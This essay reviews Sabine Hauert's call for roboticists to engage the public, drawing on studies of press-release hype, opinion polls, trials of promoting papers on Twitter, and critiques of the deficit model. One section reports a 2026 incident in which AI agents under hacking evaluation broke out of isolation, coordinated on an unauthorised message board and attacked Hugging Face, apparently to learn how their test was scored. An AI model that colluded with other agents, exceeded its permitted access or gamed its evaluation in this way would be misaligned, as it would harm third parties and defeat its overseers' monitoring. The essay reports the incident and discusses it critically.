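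The most careful evidence on where exaggeration begins comes from medicine. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if, compared with the paper, it gave readers more direct advice, presented a correlation as a cause, or applied an animal result to people more confidently.

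Between 33% and 40% of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of exaggeration. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the related news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. For animal results applied to people, the figures were 86% and 10%. The study can't prove that the press releases misled reporters, because an exciting result might tempt a press officer and a journalist separately. It also didn't examine robotics directly. Still, most of the exaggeration it found in the news was already in the universities' press releases. The study came out five months before Hauert described hype as something that happens to researchers.

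The study also has encouraging findings for Hauert. Exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to get news coverage, and releases with caveats did at least as well as those without. Sumner and colleagues could not compare two versions of the same release, but their results suggest that researchers can admit limitations without losing coverage.

### What people told pollsters

If the coverage had frightened people, surveys from the time should show it. Hauert's own website, Robohub, had already reported some of them. In 2012, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, Eurobarometer, found that more than two-thirds of Europeans had a positive view of robots, according to *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012*. Many also worried that robots would take people's jobs. In a British survey the following year, 67% of respondents were generally positive, but 90% would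 have been uncomfortable with a robot caring for their children or elderly parents, according to *New survey on public attitudes towards robots*.

The Commission published another round of its survey in June 2015, within weeks of the Nature comment. In it, 72% of Europeans agreed that robots were good for society because they help people, according to euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on Autonomous Systems published by the EC*. Opinion was generally positive but declining, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*, which also reports that 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, against 60% of people without. Experience may make people view robots more favorably, but people who already like robots are also more likely to buy one.

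Hauert describes roboticists at dinner parties reassuring the other guests by mentioning care for the elderly. British survey answers from 2012 complicate this account. Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* reports that 61% of Britons wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly and disabled people, while 64% named the military and security as a priority for robots. Many of the guests might have found care robots more disturbing than military ones. Their objection need not have come from a misunderstanding, since a person can understand a care robot well and still want a human to look after their mother.

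None of these questions measured fear of extinction, and people who think of a robot as a helpful appliance may feel differently about superintelligent software. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 British Science Association poll in which one in three people believed that the rise of AI threatened humanity. In 2015 most Europeans liked robots, many feared for jobs, and a large minority in Britain took the existential threat seriously. The worries Hauert described were real, but the public as a whole was not frightened.

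American opinion looks gloomier today. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a 2025 report in which only 39% of people in the United States were optimistic about AI. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. These polls don't form a trend with the Eurobarometer results, because they asked different people about different things. They also don't show that the press caused the worry. By 2026 many people had used AI at work or at home and had formed opinions without relying on journalists. Wanting slower development is also a preference, which researchers can't correct as they would a factual mistake.

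### The experts' own alarm

Hauert assumed that experts would steady the debate, and for years her own remarks fit that assumption. In 2016, she complained about people raising money to prevent a "robopocalypse" and told Robohub that the media offered "too much science fiction, too few facts". By July 2023, the warnings were coming from her own profession. Many leading AI researchers had just signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AIhub (2023) published a discussion of the statement among six researchers, with Hauert asking the questions.

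She said she worried "profoundly" about the public discourse. Researchers had spent years explaining AI and showing its good uses, she said, and talk of extinction was now skewing the discussion and might put newcomers off the field. She offered no recruitment figures, and the effect on recruitment has no bearing on whether the warning is true. But she also pointed out that many of the top people had signed the warning, asked whether anyone present was really worried, and said "we should also hear about that side". In 2016 she had questioned the motives of people who gave such warnings, but now she wanted to hear their reasons.

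Nobody on the panel argued the worried side. Tom Dietterich, Hauert's co-founder at AIhub, called existential threats a distraction from more immediate ones, such as faked voices and attacks on computer systems. He compared the public statements to politicians' fundraising letters, though he thought that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were sincere and that others might be exploiting them. Sanmay Das of George Mason University did not consider AI a threat on the level of nuclear war, but said that warnings from people he respected made him question himself. He added that he could not have foreseen the speed of progress in language technology "even seven or eight years ago", around the time of Hauert's comment. By his own account, then, he would have underestimated that progress if he had followed her advice in 2015 and told the public what to expect.

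Three years later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

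AIhub (2026) published a discussion of the break-in on 26 November under the title *"Rogue AI"*. Dietterich began with a familiar problem, a program that damages a computer's files before its owner can stop it. He said some old computer viruses still survive on the internet. He thought AI systems could build programs that persist in the same way, and "in that sense, we will lose control of those things". For now, a provider can stop an agent that relies on its large language model by cutting off access. But the provider has to know which agent to cut off, and agents do not yet have secure identities. He also blamed OpenAI for poor monitoring and said that no automated system is safe without people organised to watch it.

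In 2023 Dietterich had named computer security as the real danger, and in 2026 he was describing a failure of computer security, so he had not simply changed his mind. A program that nobody can delete is also far less serious than human extinction. Yet if Fast and Horvitz's workers had read his remarks in a newspaper, they would probably have marked them as fear of losing control. Hauert had listed that fear among the effects of one-sided discussion, and now Dietterich, one of AI's most sober public voices, was prepared to defend a version of it on the website he and Hauert had founded.

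Other panel members objected to the word "rogue". Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the companies to someone who brings an untrainable dog on a weak leash to a playground, then complains that the dog is wild after it bites a child. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State University also blamed the company, which he said had designed and tested the agents badly. On robotics, Hauert said that agents have a different kind of impact when they have a physical body, and that swarm researchers had long worked with agents limited by design because they built their robots that way.

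All this dates the phrase "hypothetical technology", which Hauert used in 2015 for what policymakers wanted to regulate. She never said which technology she meant. The phrase still fits machines that could wipe out humanity, which remain a forecast. But software that pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop has since broken into another company's systems. Lawmakers who began work on that problem in 2015 would have had a useful head start, since laws can take years to pass.

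Hauert's defenders can fairly reply that the case for accurate information does not depend on the risk being small. The public needs good information even more when a danger is serious than when it is imaginary. Readers of a headline about rogue AI would be better off knowing that the agents seem to have been trying to get the scoring rules, that people had failed to monitor them, and that a provider can still cut off an agent it can identify. Researchers are well placed to explain all of that, though they can't promise that the explanation will be reassuring.

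## Does outreach by researchers do what Hauert hoped

Hauert recommended social media because it let researchers reach the public without an editor. Several teams have run randomised trials, mostly on Twitter (now X), to test whether promoting papers this way brings more citations, and their results conflict.

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative trial. Its 11 authors were life scientists, most of them with large Twitter followings, and each tweeted about papers from one journal in their field. In each of ten rounds, roughly a month apart, a coordinator randomly picked five new papers from each journal. The account holder tweeted about one in their usual style and ignored the other four, leaving 110 promoted papers to compare with 440 others. Three years after each tweet, the promoted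 papers had on average 12% more citations on Google Scholar and 7% more in Web of Science, a more selective database. Chance could easily produce differences this small. They could also be real, because the trial was too small to detect them reliably. The team calculated that it would have needed at least 330 promoted papers to confirm a 12% gain and at least 770 to confirm a 7% gain.

*Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (Luc, Archer and colleagues, 2020) reported a far larger effect. A network of surgeons with about 53,000 followers between them tweeted and retweeted half of a set of 112 papers on thoracic surgery. After a year, the promoted papers had gained 3.1 citations on average, compared with 0.7 for the others. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, doubted this. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), he reported finding tweets for only 23 of the 56 promoted papers. He then rebuilt the dataset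 from public records and found no advantage for the promoted papers in any year. The surgeons stood by their result and said that Davis had counted at a different date, but they refused to release their data, which they called their intellectual property.

Trevor Branch, whose own trial was then under way, explained in a comment below Davis (2020), *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, why counting citations on a different date could not account for the disagreement. Davis found a first-year average of 1.5 for both groups. Because citations only accumulate, he would have to have counted earlier than the surgeons to get fewer for the promoted papers, and later to get more for the rest. An anonymous commenter added that the surgeons had since listed all 56 promoted papers, but that some had fewer retweets than the trial described. Without the data, the surgeons' result deserves little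 weight.

Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024) tested a weaker kind of promotion, a single post from a journal's own account, in *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*. The promoted papers received slightly fewer citations than the unpromoted ones, a difference again within the range of chance, and almost the same number of downloads. Even three years later the account had only 3,471 followers, so few people can have seen the posts.

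| Field | Papers | Promotion | Follow-up | Citations of promoted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoracic surgery (Luc and colleagues) | 112, half promoted | Tweets and retweets by a network of surgeons | 1 year | 3.1 against 0.7 (disputed) |
| Life sciences (Branch and colleagues) | 550, of which 110 promoted | One tweet by a scientist, usually with a large following | 3 years | 13.4 against 12.0 on Google Scholar (not significant) |
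| Neurosurgery (Vieli and colleagues) | 177, of which 89 promoted | One post by the journal | 2 years | 5.35 against 7.09 (not significant) |
| Cardiology | 694, half promoted | Tweets, with 24 hours of free access | 2 years | 12% more (disputed) |
| Headache | 48, half promoted | Press releases, graphics and posts on many platforms | 2 years | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
| Public health | 130, half promoted | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 2 years | 4.11 against 3.65 (not significant) |

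Branch and colleagues summarise the last three trials in the table. They point out that free access may have helped the cardiology papers, and that the gain stops being statistically significant after a correction for how unevenly citations are spread. If promotion increases citations at all, it probably increases them by about a tenth.

But Hauert wanted the public to understand robots, and citations are a poor measure of that because members of the public rarely write papers. None of these trials tested what readers had learned, so the closest measures are downloads and clicks. In the Branch trial, promoted papers from the five journals with daily figures had 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. The average tweet appeared on screens 2,973 times and led to 18 clicks. Some people who didn't click may have learned something,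 since a tweet can explain a finding by itself, but the view count indicates little about how many people read the research.

The weak effect of tweeting on citations supports one part of Hauert's case, that the incentives for outreach need to change. If tweeting reliably brought citations, committees that count citations would already be rewarding outreach.

### Does information change minds?

Hauert also assumed that people who heard from researchers would get a more accurate picture and lose some of their fears. The assumption about fears is close to what critics call the "deficit model", the idea that public worry about a technology comes from a lack of knowledge and fades once experts supply the facts. A House of Lords committee criticised this model in 2000 for treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge, according to the Royal Society's 2026 report *Science for Society*.

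Research on public attitudes gives the model little support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable towards it. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, the field of Hauert's cancer research. They gave some Americans a balanced account of its risks and benefits and others no information. The informed group did not become more favourable overall, but its members divided according to their values. People who distrusted business and inequality saw more danger, while people who favoured free markets and traditional authority saw more benefit. The experiment shows that accurate information can leave people more divided, although it tested a few paragraphs of text rather than a conversation with a roboticist, who can answer questions.

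If public worries about AI came mainly from ignorance, as the model implies, experts should worry about different things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024 and compares some of them with a British public survey. Asked how AI could harm people's lives, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Knowledge may explain some of that gap, but so may the fact that many of the researchers make a living from AI. The comparison is rough because only about 5% of the researchers invited completed the survey, and they came from many countries while the public sample was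 British.

The researchers also wrote down their main worry about AI. About 5% named the public's poor understanding of it, another 5% named hype, and 3% named existential risk. One researcher feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions", which was Hauert's argument in 2015. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the 3% to counter the prominence of extinction in public debate. But the question allowed only one main worry, so a researcher who feared both job losses and extinction might have written about jobs. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

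Hauert's contribution relies on the deficit model when it treats fear as a product of one-sided information. Its request that researchers report results and admit limitations relies on that model much less, because people need those facts whether or not the facts calm them. An engineer can correct a newspaper reader who believes that an artificial arm reads minds, but has no special authority over whether a hospital should replace a nurse with a robot.

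### Listening as well as explaining

Critics of the deficit model usually recommend two-way engagement, in which researchers also listen to people and may change their work in response. Hauert had a part in one example as a member of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning. The group commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to survey the public and hold discussions with some of them, and published the results in 2017. Once participants had examples to discuss, they judged each use of machine learning separately, asking who would benefit, whether the task needed the technology and how serious a mistake would be. They worried that machine learning might harm them, replace them, make services impersonal or restrict their choices. The first two worries are on the list of "real issues" that Hauert published the same year.

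These discussions brought out public concerns that a video or tweet could not. A researcher can answer the question about mistakes with error rates, but more facts would not settle whether people want a personal service from a machine. However, the method reaches few people at considerable cost, and the organisation that commissions a dialogue can ignore the result. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, partly address the last problem by placing public engagement in a plan that also includes ethics, technical standards and regulation, which gives people some way to influence the rules that machines must meet.

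The public seems to want such conversations. In CaSE's *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), a British survey by an organisation that campaigns for science, 77% of adults wanted researchers to talk to the public more about the ethics of their work and its effects on society. But according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey of researchers, AI researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public and want people involved "downstream", once a technology exists, rather than "upstream", when researchers and funders decide what to build.

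Even the critics' own institutions still use the old model. In its 2026 recommendations, the Royal Society asks scientists to start public dialogue on new technologies early. It also asks companies, especially those working on AI, to "demystify" their technologies in ways that will "improve social acceptance", and to use schools to "habituate technology". This goes further than Hauert did in 2015, because a company that sets out to win acceptance has already decided how the discussion should end. She wanted a balanced discussion, which might end with people rejecting a product.

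A British programme called Demystifying AI has a similar problem. In four months, 15 science centres reached 70,000 children, families and educators, according to the Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national 'Demystifying AI' programme*. The 184 AI professionals who took part gave more than 1,400 hours, or nearly eight hours each. Professional communicators designed the activities and researchers came to help, which is the kind of joint outreach Hauert wanted. The association says the programme increased public "understanding, confidence and trust around AI". But attendance doesn't measure any of these, and understanding AI better might well lead a visitor to trust it less.

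### What became of Sawyer and JIBO

Hauert's examples of successful public attention have not aged well. She had compared a video of Rethink Robotics' Sawyer robot with Rodney Brooks's 1986 paper. Rethink closed in October 2018 after disappointing sales and a failed plan to sell the business, and the German HAHN Group then bought its patents and brands. The company had lasted about ten years, while researchers had already been citing Brooks's paper for nearly thirty when Hauert made the comparison.

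Supporters of JIBO, the crowdfunded home robot, fared worse. The company had promised delivery by the end of 2015, but most backers waited until the autumn of 2017. The company sold its assets the following year. In early 2019 the robots began playing a message that their servers would soon shut down and many of their functions would stop working.

Neither failure refutes what Hauert wrote, since a company can influence public discussion and still go bankrupt. She was also right that public enthusiasm could fund robotics. But JIBO's backers paid for a promise that overstated what the company could deliver and when. That was hopeful hype by Hauert's definition, and she had offered it as a reason to do more outreach.

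The Branch trial shows a more general weakness in attention metrics, the counts of views, shares, comments and likes that Hauert wanted funders and universities to value. The team recorded each paper's Altmetric score, which combines mentions in newspapers, on blogs and on social media. After three years, the promoted papers scored 81% higher than the others. The coordinator had chosen them at random, so they were no better on average. They scored higher because somebody with a following had mentioned them. A committee that relied on such scores to decide academic promotions would partly be rewarding researchers for knowing people with followings.

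Attention can also go to work that may be wrong. Altmetric counts 10,035 X users who shared the disputed trial by Luc and colleagues. The count includes users regardless of their opinion of the trial, so some may have been critics.

The number of followers is also an unreliable measure. The most popular account in the Branch trial had 39,429 followers at the start and averaged about two clicks per tweet, while Branch's own account had fewer than 10,000 followers and averaged 54. The two accounts promoted papers from different journals, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a small, interested audience can apparently be more useful than a large, uninterested one, which is encouraging for researchers put off by the years it takes to build a following.

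### The hurdles eleven years on

Hauert thought researchers lacked skills, time, an audience and professional credit. A British study published the year she wrote suggests that she overestimated their lack of skills, at least among scientists in general. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Factors affecting public engagement by researchers study released*, 63% of researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics felt equipped to engage with the public, up from 51% in 2006. Just over half wanted to do more of it. The biggest barrier, named by 61%, was competing pressure on their time. Only 37% considered public engagement a core part of their role. Training may still have been worthwhile, since researchers who feel equipped are not necessarily good at engagement, but it could not have given them more time.

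Robohub's workshop in Seattle that May was an example of what Hauert meant by training. Participants learned how to write a headline that would "drive traffic", how to approach journalists and how to avoid common mistakes. Afterwards, staff at a stand in the exhibition hall gave individual advice. Much of the workshop taught promotion on particular websites, and those skills go out of date. In a 2023 survey cited by Branch and colleagues, 54% of nearly 9,200 scientists who used Twitter had left it or cut back in the previous six months. A researcher who had followed Hauert's advice and spent years building an audience there might have had to start again elsewhere.

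Lack of time and credit remains a problem. The Royal Society reported in 2026 that British researchers viewed public engagement positively but often lacked the time, skills, support or money to do it well. Like Hauert, it recommends training, credit in promotion decisions, and shared resources for universities in the same region. It also wants funders to publish annual targets for the share of their research budgets spent on engagement. This resembles her 0.1%, except that each funder would choose its own figure and keep control of the money.

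The Royal Society identifies online harassment as an obstacle to outreach, which Hauert didn't mention in 2015. It wants universities to prepare researchers for abuse and to name staff responsible for helping those who receive it. It also proposes a code of practice that would require scientists and press officers to describe research in measured, accurate terms. Robohub gives researchers control over articles about their work, and a code like this would at least set a standard for how they use that control.

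Some incentives have changed. The physicist Athene Donald, writing about the same report in *Science, Society and Responsibility* (2026), says that every part of UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, now expects researchers to do some public engagement. But expecting outreach is a weaker incentive than rewarding it, and a university that adds outreach to a lecturer's duties without removing anything makes the shortage of time worse.

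Reformers of research assessment have moved away from the kind of measurement Hauert proposed. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment asked institutions to stop judging researchers by the journals that publish them. Members of CoARA, a coalition formed in Europe in 2022, promise to rely mainly on expert judgement and to recognise a wider range of work. Both reforms make it easier to give credit for outreach, but they discourage committees from simply adding up views and likes. Watching a researcher's video takes longer than checking its view count, but it lets a committee see whether the researcher admitted what the robot could not do.

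Such reforms mainly help researchers at universities, but a growing share of AI research takes place in companies. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that companies tend to be secretive, which could make it harder for the public to hear from the people who do the work. More than three-quarters of their survey respondents worked in universities or research organisations. An engineer at an AI company may need the employer's permission to speak, even with training, time and a large following.
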